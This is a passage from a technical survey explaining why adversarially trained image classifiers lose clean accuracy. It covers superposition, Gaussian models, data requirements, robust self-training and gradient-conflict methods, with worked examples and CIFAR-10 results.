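Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial vulnerability to the way a network represents features. A layer with n dimensions can hold at most n feature directions at right angles to each other. If few features are active at once, it can hold many more by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. An attacker can exploit this overlap. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, activating each by 0.05 shifts the target by 0.5.

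Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer, the networks represented more of them and became more vulnerable. Adversarial training had the opposite effect and roughly halved the average overlap between features. Vulnerability didn't depend only on the amount of superposition. It dipped when features formed opposite pairs, and robust networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) removed superposition from a toy network, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

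The evidence from real networks is weaker, because nobody can directly set how much superposition they have. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18s. These autoencoders try to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time, and they did so more accurately for robust networks, which may mean that those networks have less superposition. But a network that has dropped its non-robust features has fewer features to store, so the account of Ilyas and colleagues predicts the same result. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) combines the two accounts and finds that the features dropped under adversarial training overlapped more with other features than those that remained.

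The accounts differ most on whether the trade-off can be avoided. Gorton and Lewis call it fundamental and unavoidable, because a network that gives up superposition can represent fewer features. That is true for a network of fixed size, but a wide enough network could give every feature its own direction and so avoid the trade-off. Extra width doesn't help in the example of Tsipras and colleagues.

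### Exact results for Gaussian classes

For simple distributions, one can calculate the trade-off exactly. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, studied two classes that form round normal clouds of equal size, centred on +μ and −μ. Let π be the share of inputs in class +1 and q = ln((1 − π)/π). With variance 1 in every direction, the most accurate classifier on clean inputs predicts +1 when x·μ > q/2. An ℓ2 attack of size ε acts as if it moved each centre towards the other by ε, and the most robust classifier predicts +1 when

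(1 − ε/‖μ‖) · x·μ > q/2

If the classes are equally common, q is 0 and the two rules are identical. The attack still causes errors, but defending against it does not reduce clean accuracy. If one class is rarer, the threshold moves. The table shows an example from the paper, with ‖μ‖ = 1, ε = 0.5 and a fifth of the inputs in class +1.

| Rule | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best on clean inputs | 88.8% | 79.2% |
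| Best under attack | 86.3% | 81.4% |
| Always predict −1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The robust rule does better under attack mainly by sacrificing accuracy on the rarer class. It correctly labels only 35% of clean +1 inputs, compared with 62% for the other rule. A classifier that ignores the input is also more robust than the most accurate classifier. Dobriban and colleagues found a similar effect with three classes arranged along a line, making up 35%, 30% and 35% of the data, where a classifier can become more robust by never predicting the middle class. Class imbalance can't explain the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, though, because its ten classes are the same size.

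Even with balanced classes, a trade-off appears if some features are more precise than others. The most robust classifier then uses the weights

w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ

where Σ is the covariance matrix within each class, I is the identity matrix and τ rises from zero as the budget grows. For independent features, the weight on feature i is its mean divided by its variance plus τ.

Suppose one feature has a mean of y and a standard deviation of 1, while another has a mean of 0.1y and a standard deviation of 0.05. The second feature is more informative, but its signal is much smaller. The best weights for clean inputs are 1 and 40, which give 98.7% clean accuracy but only 9.0% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.2. The most robust weights are about 0.83 and 0.47, which raise robust accuracy to 79.6% but reduce clean accuracy to 85.5%. If both features had the same variance, optimizing for robustness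 would shrink both weights in the same proportion and the predictions wouldn't change.

### Linear transformers with unlimited data

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) extended this result to models that learn from examples in their input. A linear transformer is a simplified version of the network behind language models, with linear attention. It receives labelled examples and one unlabelled input, and predicts the missing label without changing its weights. All the tasks are rotated copies of one problem with two balanced Gaussian classes, and the attacker can perturb only the unlabelled input.

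Let r be the number of different variances among the independent directions in which the class means differ. In the two-feature example, r is 2. Kumano proved that an adversarially trained transformer with at least r layers approaches the best possible robust accuracy as the numbers of training tasks and examples grow. With unlimited tasks and examples, its clean error is the lowest possible if r is 1 or the budget is zero, but stays above that minimum by a fixed amount if r is at least 2 and the budget is positive.

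The theorem also assumes that the budget is smaller than the length of the mean vector and that the loss function is smooth and convex, like the logistic loss. The drop in clean accuracy comes from the data rather than the transformer, so any model that reaches the best robust accuracy on these tasks must also lose clean accuracy.

Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary attention on two-class image tasks. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, it raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4%, and the drop in clean accuracy (from 78.0% to 74.6%) was within the variation between runs. These results fit the theorem but don't test it, since the images aren't Gaussian and the data were limited.

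### Linear regression and the role of noise

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, worked out the trade-off for predicting a number instead of a class. The target is y = x·θ₀ plus noise with variance σ², and the inputs are independent standard normal values. For a model with weights θ, the average squared error on clean inputs is

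s² = σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖²

An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can push the prediction ε‖θ‖ further from the target, which raises the average squared error to

s² + ε²‖θ‖² + 2√(2/π) · ε‖θ‖ · s

The best compromises between clean error and error under attack all come from shrinking the true weights θ₀ by some factor. With ‖θ₀‖ = 1, σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the true weights give a clean error of 1 and an error under attack of 2.05. Halving them raises the clean error to 1.25 and lowers the error under attack to 1.76, which is almost the lowest possible. Javanmard and colleagues proved that adversarial training reaches these best compromises as the amount of data per weight grows without limit, so more data doesn't remove the trade-off.

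At modest budgets, the trade-off arises only when there is noise. If σ is zero, the formula gives the lowest error under attack at the true weights for any ε up to √(2/π), or about 0.8, because the model then fits the target perfectly and leaves no error for the attack to enlarge. With any noise, even the true weights leave some error, and shrinking them slightly reduces the error under attack at every positive budget.

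### How quickly the cost fades

All these results depend on the perturbation budget ε, and when ε is small the loss of accuracy can be tiny. Morris and colleagues proved this for two classes when any decision boundary is allowed. They showed that, within any bounded region, the boundaries of the most robust and most accurate classifiers are at most a constant times √ε apart, or a constant times ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth enough. The main condition is that the balance between the classes changes steadily across the most accurate boundary.

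In the two-feature example, reducing the budget from 0.2 to 0.02 cuts the loss in clean accuracy from 13 percentage points to about 0.03. At 0.02, the attack can no longer reverse the precise feature, which has a mean of 0.1.

This result is consistent with that of Tsipras and colleagues, whose budget is always at least twice the weak features' mean, whereas Morris and colleagues keep the distribution fixed and let the budget shrink. The constant depends on the distribution and can be large. The finite-data version of the theorem needs a number of samples that grows like (1/ε)^k, where k is at least 1.5 times the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that would be more than 10^6,000 images, so this version offers no guarantee for real training sets.

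### Which assumptions natural images meet

An attack that makes an image's true label ambiguous mainly limits robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues found such ambiguity in some CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255. This ambiguity forces a loss of clean accuracy only if the altered images also resemble real images from another class, so that a classifier can't get both right.

People can still classify most images correctly after an attack, and images from different classes in standard datasets are generally further apart than twice the usual perturbation budget. If all possible images from different classes were that far apart, a classifier could give each input the label of the nearest real image and be perfectly accurate with or without an attack. This is impossible for the normal distributions used in the proofs, because their classes overlap everywhere.

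It is harder to tell whether the reliable features of photographs are imperfect, like x₁. They probably are for the few CIFAR-10 images that people misread even without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that networks outperform people on some benchmarks because they use brittle features that people ignore. The argument seems weaker for large, clear photographs, where the object's shape is usually enough to determine the label.

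The relabelling experiments show that photographs contain useful features that small perturbations can reverse. They don't show whether these features add anything to the robust ones. A network that gets 43.7% of test images right from non-robust features might be right only on images that a good robust classifier would also get right. In that case, ignoring the non-robust features would not lower accuracy.

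Current networks also don't seem to have reached a limit set by the data. Larger models and more training images have raised clean and robust accuracy together, which would be impossible if earlier networks already had the best achievable combination. So at least part of the observed loss of accuracy must have another cause. To show that the rest is unavoidable, researchers would need to find non-robust features that correct mistakes no robust classifier could avoid.

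## Explanations that blame limited data or training instead

Robust training could lower accuracy even if there is a classifier that is both accurate and robust on photographs. The training set may be too small to identify that classifier, gradient descent may settle on a different one, or the training loss may reward the wrong behaviour. In each case the drop in accuracy is avoidable in principle, but the remedies differ.

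### The distance between classes

A classifier can be perfectly accurate with or without an attack if all possible images from different classes are more than 2ε apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested this condition in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* by measuring the ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels. Their datasets included SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

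| Dataset | Budget ε | 2ε | Closest training pair | Closest test and training pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The last two rows leave out a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and a few very noisy images.

Yang and colleagues also gave an explicit example of such a classifier. Let r be half the smallest distance between classes, and for each class i let

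f_i(x) = (distance from x to the nearest possible image of class i) / r

The classifier picks the class with the lowest value. For an image of class y, f_y is 0 and every other value is at least 2. Moving the image by less than r changes each value by less than 1, so f_y stays the lowest. With the CIFAR-10 distances, r is about 27/255, more than three times the usual budget.

The proof works because f can't change quickly. A function is L-locally Lipschitz at radius r if moving the input by any distance t up to r changes each output by at most L·t, and f satisfies this with L = 1/r.

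But the existence of this classifier doesn't mean it can be learned. It needs the distance to every possible image of a class, and a training set contains only a sample. If it used distances to the training images instead, it would be a nearest-neighbour classifier, which is far less accurate on CIFAR-10 than an ordinary network. Computation may be another obstacle. Yang and colleagues cite an example by Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn in which finding a robust and accurate classifier is much harder than finding one that is only accurate.

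The distances are also weak evidence that the classes themselves are separated. Yang and colleagues accept that they measured samples, but argue that close pairs must be rare because the test sets contain none. In high dimensions, though, even classes that overlap everywhere rarely produce two similar samples. One example is the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues with 10,000 weak features and a budget of 0.06, on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust. Each weak feature has a standard deviation of 1, so among 50,000 inputs even the closest pair from opposite classes would differ by about 4 on some feature, which is more than 30 times 2ε. A sample from this distribution would pass the separation test more easily than any of the four image datasets.

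### Robust on the training images only

Yang and colleagues also asked whether existing methods fail to make networks smooth or fail to generalise. For each network, they estimated a Lipschitz constant by searching around every test image for the steepest change in the outputs. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results under ten-step PGD. The figures for training data under attack are calculated from the gaps they report.

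| Training | Clean, training set | Clean, test set | PGD, training set | PGD, test set | Lipschitz estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 426 |
| Gradient penalty | 94.9% | 80.7% | 25.3% | 21.3% | 29 |
| PGD | 99.8% | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% | 26 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 98.9% | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 13 |
| TRADES, β = 6, with dropout | 96.6% | 84.7% | 78.8% | 52.3% | 8 |

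Smoother networks were more robust overall, but smoothness can't fully explain robustness. The network with the gradient penalty was nearly as smooth as the PGD-trained one but had half its robust accuracy.

The gap between accuracy on training and test images is more informative. The PGD-trained network classified almost every clean training image and 93% of the attacked ones correctly, so neither its size nor the optimiser prevented it from being accurate and robust on the training set. It did worse on new images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, narrowed the gap. On SVHN with β = 3, it raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and PGD accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. For the PGD-trained network on CIFAR-10, however, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points.

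### Why robustness can need more data

A dataset can be large enough to train an accurate classifier but too small to train a robust one. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for two Gaussian classes centred on +θ and −θ.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a mean of y and a standard deviation of 5, where y is the label, +1 or −1. We learn from one example x by using y·x as the weights. Without noise, every weight would be 1, but noise raises their average absolute value to about 4. Most of that noise cancels when we sum over the features to score a new input. For class +1, the score averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,500, so clean accuracy is above 99.9%.

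An attack's effects on the score add up instead of cancelling, because the attack follows the sign of every weight. With a budget of 0.5, it lowers the score by about 20,000, and the classifier gets almost every input wrong. If we average 25 examples instead, the noise in each weight falls from 5 to 1. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 5,800, and robust accuracy is close to 100%.

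In general, the noise must fall until the attack can no longer exploit it, which takes a number of examples proportional to ε²√d, while one example is enough for clean accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues showed that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, the expected robust error is close to one half, no better than always giving the same label. In their proof, the attacker subtracts the learner's best estimate of the class centre from inputs of one class and adds it to inputs of the other. With few examples, that estimate is small enough to be an allowed perturbation, and the shifted classes look identical to anyone who has seen only those examples.

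The size of the gap depends on the data. When every feature is exactly +1 or −1, rounding each value to the nearer of the two removes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough to train the classifier. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images that robust training needed. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

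On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. This supports the theory's explanation of low robust accuracy. The theory doesn't explain why clean accuracy falls, because in the Gaussian model a classifier trained on enough data to be robust is also accurate.

### How correct extra data can raise clean error

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, found that limited data can lower clean accuracy too. They studied linear regression without noise, where attacks never change the right answer and the true weights have no error with or without an attack. Even in this setting, training on attacked inputs can make clean predictions worse.

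Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), whose target is 1. Many weights fit it, and the learner picks the smallest, (0, 0, 1). An attack now changes the example to (1, 1, 0), for which the right answer is still 1. The smallest weights that fit both are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight has moved towards the truth and the second away from it. If the features are uncorrelated and the first two have average squares of 1 and 10, the clean error changes as follows:

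before: 1 × 1² + 10 × 0² = 1

after: 1 × 0.5² + 10 × 0.5² = 2.75

The added example was correct, but choosing the smallest weights increased the error because it split the correction equally between a feature that matters little and one that matters a lot. If both features had the same average square, the error would have fallen. With enough data to determine every weight, it would fall to zero. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the difference in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as they added labelled images.

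### Robust self-training

One remedy is to keep the robust model's predictions close to the ordinary model's. Robust self-training does this by training an ordinary model, using it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs, and then training a robust model on all the data.

In the example, robustness requires the first two weights to add up to 1. Of the weights that do, (0.91, 0.09, 1) give predictions closest to the ordinary model's on typical inputs. A model with these weights has a clean error of 0.09, much lower than the ordinary model's. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in this noiseless setting, with unlimited unlabelled inputs, the robust model never has a higher clean error than the ordinary one, and attacks do not increase its error.

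They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a 28-layer network, a budget of 8/255 and a 20-step attack.

| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | None | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training, PGD | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

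The extra images improved both measures, consistent with Yu and colleagues' finding that unlabelled images reduce bias. But they also improved ordinary training. When both methods used the extra images, clean accuracy was still 4.6 points lower with PGD training than with ordinary training, compared with 7.9 points lower without them. The gap did not close as it should under the theorem, perhaps because 500,000 images are too few or because photographs violate its assumptions.

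The loss in clean accuracy also depends on the kind of attack. Robust training against small rotations and shifts raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0% without extra images.

### Robust solutions that gradient descent misses

More data wouldn't help if gradient descent produced a fragile network even when an equally accurate robust one existed. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Averaging* that this happens for data in k clusters whose centres are orthogonal and have length √d, with each cluster belonging to one of two classes.

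A robust network can give each cluster its own neuron. Gradient descent instead sets every neuron for a class to roughly the average of that class's cluster centres. Clean accuracy is nearly perfect either way, but an attacker can push an input against all the centres at once. With d features and k clusters, this reduces the distance needed to change the network's answer from around √d to around √(d/k). For ten clusters and 3,072 features, an input at a cluster centre is about 17.5 from the averaging network's boundary. The boundary could be as far as 39 away, half the distance between two centres.

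Telling the network which cluster each example belongs to fixes this in theory. Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent then learns the clusters separately and reaches a robust distance proportional to √d. To test this on photographs, they merged the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and trained networks with either two labels or the original ten. The ten-label networks were more robust on the two-way task. This is modest support for the theory, since ordinary networks trained with all ten labels still fail under standard attacks. The proof also covers only two-layer networks with a fixed second layer and tiny initial weights. It requires d to be at least on the order of k¹⁰, or about ten billion features for ten clusters, although a synthetic test with 3,072 features showed the same averaging.

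In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) reached a related result for data in which each input combines a few of many possible features. After ordinary training, a neuron responds mainly to one or a few features but also gives a tiny weight to all the others. They call this a dense mixture.

Suppose an input has 25 active features out of 10,000, each with a value of 0.2 or −0.2, and the classifier adds up the 25 matching neurons to get a score of 1. If each neuron responds only to its own feature, an attacker needs an ℓ2 change of 0.2 to bring the score to zero. If every neuron also has a weight of 0.01 on each other feature, clean inputs are hardly affected, because few features are active and their signs mostly cancel. But an attacker can now lower all 25 neurons together by moving all 10,000 features slightly in the same direction, so an ℓ2 change of about 0.04 is enough.

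Allen-Zhu and Li proved that the mixtures in each neuron's weights remain even with unlimited training data and weight decay, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the fragility in this setting. Adversarial training removes the mixtures and leaves most of each neuron's weights intact. Even training on single-step attacks is enough to make the network robust to every perturbation of the same size. The theorem assumes orthogonal features and a two-layer network that has already had ordinary training.

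In their experiments with a ResNet-34, most neurons kept similar weights after adversarial training, as the theory predicts. However, clean accuracy was above 80% for the ordinary networks and above 65% for the robust ones. Both theories explain why ordinary training gives fragile networks, but neither explains the drop in clean accuracy, because in both models the robust network is almost perfectly accurate on clean inputs.

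### Whether training has the wrong target

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, blame the loss instead. Let p(y|x) be the true class probabilities at x and p_θ the network's. Adversarial training in effect minimises the average of

max over x′ in the budget of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p_θ(y|x′) )

Suppose the true probability that an image shows a cat is 70% for x and 90% for a neighbouring image x′. This loss pushes the network towards 70% at both, so even the true probabilities don't minimise it. Pang and colleagues replace p(y|x) with p(y|x′), so the target at x′ becomes 90%. The true probabilities then give a loss of zero, and accuracy and robustness no longer conflict.

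Nobody knows p(y|x′) for a photograph, so the new loss can't be computed directly. If a true distance replaces KL, though, the usual robust error R limits the new error S:

∣R − C∣ ≤ S ≤ R + C

C measures how much the true probabilities change within the budget. Lowering R helps at first, but if C is 0.12 and training lowers R to 0.05, S must be at least 0.07. In a one-dimensional test, S started to rise once R fell to about C.

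Training with plain distances worked poorly, so Pang and colleagues used squared error instead. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and large loss values clipped, this raised TRADES's clean accuracy from 81.5% to 83.8% and its AutoAttack accuracy from 49.1% to 49.6%. For PGD training, clean accuracy rose by 0.3 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 1.2. These improvements are useful and require no extra computation, but ordinary ResNet-18s reach about 95% on clean images, so most of the drop in clean accuracy remains.

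The diagnosis also depends on true label probabilities that vary within the budget. If every photograph has one right label that small changes preserve, C is zero and both losses have the same ideal solution. Pang and colleagues assume that the most likely label stays the same, so they keep the usual test of robust accuracy. On the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, the attack changes the most likely label. The new definition would count the attacker's label as correct there, which removes the conflict by definition but doesn't protect against the attack. Pang and colleagues accept that a trade-off can remain when data are limited.

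### How close the robust boundary comes to the optimal one

Morris and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the classifier, the most robust boundary approaches the most accurate one as the budget ε shrinks. The two classes have equal density at the most accurate boundary, because otherwise a small shift would remove more errors on one class than it added on the other. If the most robust boundary is flat, class A's density at a distance ε into its own side equals class B's density at a distance ε into the other side. If the densities change at a limited rate, these two conditions differ by an amount proportional to ε. If the difference between the densities also grows steadily away from the most accurate boundary, shifting that boundary by a distance proportional to ε is enough to satisfy the second condition.

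In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes, with a fifth of the inputs in one of them, the most accurate threshold is 0.69. The most robust threshold gets closer to it as the budget shrinks, from 1.39 at a budget of 0.5 to 0.77 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.01.

The √ε guarantee for optimal boundaries with corners is weaker, but it still greatly improves on an earlier bound by two of the same authors, which was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)). For CIFAR-10, cutting ε tenfold would tighten that earlier bound by less than 0.1%.

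The new bound is still largely uninformative for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For smooth boundaries, its constant typically grows in proportion to the input dimension d. CIFAR-10 has d = 3,072, and 3,072 × 8/255 is about 96, while two images can be at most 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. The theorem assumes nonzero data density at every possible input, so it doesn't cover the separated classes of Yang and colleagues. It also describes the best possible robust classifier, which gradient descent may not find.

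### Evidence that would separate the explanations

If the trade-off is unavoidable, some loss of clean accuracy will remain however much data is available, whereas the finite-data explanation predicts that the loss will fall to zero as the data grows. Researchers could test this by training ordinary and robust networks in the same way on ever larger sets of new photographs and measuring where the difference in clean accuracy levels off. They would need several budgets and a wide range of dataset sizes. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical study by Min and colleagues in which the difference first grows and then disappears at small budgets, but never disappears at large ones.

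Testing the training-based explanations requires holding the photographs fixed. Adding generated images nearly does this if the generator was trained only on the original training set, because the images then add no new information about the world. In the comparisons that Pang and colleagues list, a WideResNet-70-16 trained on CIFAR-10 alone had 85.3% clean accuracy and 57.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. A later network with the same architecture, trained with a million such images, had 86.9% and 63.6%. It also trained for four times as many epochs, which may explain some of the improvement. Even so, the original photographs clearly contained enough information to improve both accuracies, and the first network's training had not used it.

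## Conflict between the clean and adversarial training objectives

The clean loss and the adversarial loss depend on the same weights, so each update affects both. Let g_c be the gradient of the clean loss with respect to the weights, and g_a the gradient of the adversarial loss. A small step of length η against a unit vector v lowers the clean loss by about η(g_c·v) and the adversarial loss by about η(g_a·v). If g_c·g_a is negative, a small step against one gradient alone raises the other loss.

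The weak features in the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues produce such a conflict. Giving them more weight can lower the clean loss but raises the adversarial loss, because the attack reverses the sign of their averages.

Several training methods try to reduce this conflict, or what their designers think causes it. Some may raise clean accuracy only by lowering robust accuracy, as reducing β does in TRADES.

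### Measuring the conflict

*Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, which Zhiyu Xue and colleagues presented at the British Machine Vision Conference in November 2025, measures conflict as

μ = ‖g_c‖ · ‖g_a‖ · (1 − cos(g_c, g_a))

A low μ is meant to show that both losses have nearly converged and that their gradients point in similar directions. But μ depends on the gradients' lengths as well as the angle between them. Two gradients of length 10 with a cosine of 0.99 point in almost the same direction, yet their μ is 1, the same as for two perpendicular gradients of length 1. μ is also positive for gradients with a cosine of 0.5, although a small gradient descent step on either loss lowers both.

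Xue and colleagues argue that conflict grows with the perturbation budget. Their proof starts from an identity:

μ = ½‖g_a − g_c‖² − ½(‖g_a‖ − ‖g_c‖)²

μ can't exceed half the squared distance between the two gradients. For a small perturbation δ, that distance is roughly proportional to the length of δ, so the upper limit on μ is proportional to ε². Under an ℓ∞ budget, the squared length of δ is at most dε², where d is the number of pixel values. The theorem gives d²ε², which for CIFAR-10 is 3,072 times looser than necessary. An upper limit doesn't show that conflict must grow with ε, especially since training at a different budget leads to different weights.

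The direct evidence comes from a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 2s, for which the worst attack has an exact formula. Xue and colleagues found that as the attack budget ε rose from 0.05 to 0.3, μ grew almost in proportion to ε², while clean and robust accuracy both fell. They attribute the fall to the conflict, but a larger budget makes the task harder even without a conflict. Their measurements on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 compare networks, datasets and attacks at a single budget, so they don't test the claim on photographs.

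The two gradients can conflict strongly late in training even when nothing is wrong. When a weighted sum of the two losses reaches a minimum, the weighted gradients cancel, so they are either both zero or point in opposite directions. This also happens at the best achievable compromises, where no small step lowers both losses.

### Averaging and projecting

The usual method updates the weights with an average of g_c and g_a. Conflict-aware training instead sets a target γ for the cosine between the update and the clean gradient. If φ, the cosine between g_c and g_a, is at most γ, the update is

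g* = g_a + k·g_c, where k = (‖g_a‖/‖g_c‖) · (γ√(1 − φ²) − φ√(1 − γ²)) / √(1 − γ²)

This adds just enough of the clean gradient to bring the cosine up to γ. If φ is above γ, the update is g_c alone.

If g_c = (1, 0) and g_a = (−0.6, 0.8), their cosine is −0.6. A step against their average, (0.2, 0.4), lowers both losses at a rate of 0.45 per unit of distance. With γ = 0.8, k is 1.67 and the conflict-aware update is (1.07, 0.8). A step against it lowers the clean loss at a rate of 0.8 and leaves the adversarial loss unchanged. At this γ, the update would raise the adversarial loss if the cosine were below −0.6.

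The projection protects clean accuracy better than averaging does when the adversarial gradient is much longer than the clean one. If g_a is three times as long, the average becomes (−0.4, 1.2) and raises the clean loss, while the conflict-aware update keeps its direction and still lowers the clean loss.

Xue and colleagues motivate the rule with the case where the two gradients are equal in length and exactly opposite. Their average is then zero, so training gets stuck. But when φ = −1, their formula gives k = ‖g_a‖/‖g_c‖, which makes g* zero as well. The rule is still a weighted sum of the two gradients, with weights that change from batch to batch and favour the clean loss when the two gradients conflict.

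### What conflict-aware training gains

Xue and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with a maximum perturbation of 8/255, once with equal weights on the clean and adversarial losses and once with γ = 0.8. The table gives accuracy under several attacks.

| Attack | Equal weights | Conflict-aware |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 86.6% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 47.0% | 74.4% |
| PGD, 32/255 | 38.8% | 70.3% |
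| APGD-CE, 8/255 | 40.0% | 63.0% |
| Targeted APGD, ℓ2 0.5 | 53.3% | 53.6% |
| Targeted APGD, ℓ2 1.0 | 27.6% | 26.1% |
| AutoAttack | Not reported | 35.2% |

The 27-point gain under PGD is almost certainly an illusion. Quadrupling the attack budget reduced the conflict-aware network's accuracy by only 4 points, whereas Crawford and colleagues' adversarially trained network fell from 61.6% to 1.4% over the same range. AutoAttack broke another 39% of images that PGD had missed. PGD also worked badly on the network with equal weights, so neither PGD figure is reliable.

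Xue and colleagues checked for gradient masking with the Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, and the conflict-aware networks did better than the others. But the attack left even an ordinarily trained network with 70.3% accuracy, so it was too weak to rule out masking.

The targeted ℓ2 attacks give the fairest matched comparison. Under these, the two networks are about equally robust, and the conflict-aware one is 4 points more accurate on clean images. However, comparison with TRADES suggests that the conflict-aware method does not improve the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. With γ = 0.9, the conflict-aware network's clean accuracy rises to 90.1% and its AutoAttack accuracy falls to 24.7%. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, TRADES reached 89.5% clean accuracy and 37.7% accuracy under PGD-20 at β = 0.2, and 91.3% and 26.5% at β = 0.1. AutoAttack would probably lower those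 PGD-20 figures by a few points, which would put the two methods on roughly the same trade-off curve.

### Less conflict without better accuracy

If conflict lowers accuracy, reducing it should help. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) tested this in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*. They trained networks on clean and attacked images, with an extra penalty on the distance between the two images' internal representations. They measured the cosine between the gradients of this penalty and of the classification losses with respect to the weights, which is a slightly different conflict from the one Xue and colleagues measure.

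The penalty can shrink the distance by pulling the attacked image's representation towards the clean one, or by pulling the clean representation towards the attacked one. Waseda and colleagues prevented the second by treating the clean representation as a fixed target, a technique they call stop-gradient.

They also changed batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activity using statistics from the current batch. Clean and attacked images have different statistics, so each kind had its own normalisation layers during training. At test time, the network uses only the layers for attacked images, so there is no need to detect whether an image has been attacked.

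The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Change | Gradient cosine | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.06 | 82.93% | 46.50% |
| Stop-gradient | 0.68 | 82.47% | 45.21% |
| Separate normalisation | 0.14 | 84.35% | 47.96% |
| Both | 0.59 | 85.51% | 49.30% |

Stop-gradient removed most of the conflict, but by itself it slightly lowered both clean and adversarial accuracy. Separate normalisation barely affected the conflict but raised both accuracies by about 1.5 points. Stop-gradient improved accuracy only when normalisation was also separate. Reducing the conflict is therefore not enough to improve accuracy, and the gradient cosine is a poor predictor of which network will be more accurate.

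Together, the two changes raised clean and AutoAttack accuracy by more than 2.5 points each, but clean accuracy is still more than 9 points below the 95% that ordinary ResNet-18s reach. On CIFAR-100, adding stop-gradient on top of separate normalisation raised clean accuracy from 62.4% to 67.0% and left AutoAttack accuracy almost unchanged (22.5% and 22.3%).

### Boundaries that move too far

*Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off* (Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2022) offers another explanation, arguing that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary further from images than necessary in certain adversarial directions. For example, if robustness requires a distance of 8/255 but training produces 20/255, the extra space may contain real images of the neighbouring class, which the network will then mislabel.

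*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) gives a similar explanation. It found that more images had an excessive margin as the training budget grew, especially images near the boundary, but it only suggests that this might be why accuracy is lost.

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's method, HAT, adds deliberately mislabelled examples to the training data to limit how far training moves the decision boundary. In effect, this adds another term to the TRADES loss. In a later comparison on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, HAT reaches 59.2% clean accuracy and 23.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 55.4% and 24.5% for TRADES. The gain in clean accuracy is attractive given the small loss of robust accuracy, but the HAT figures come from earlier work, so the training setups may differ.

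### Smoother changes towards the boundary

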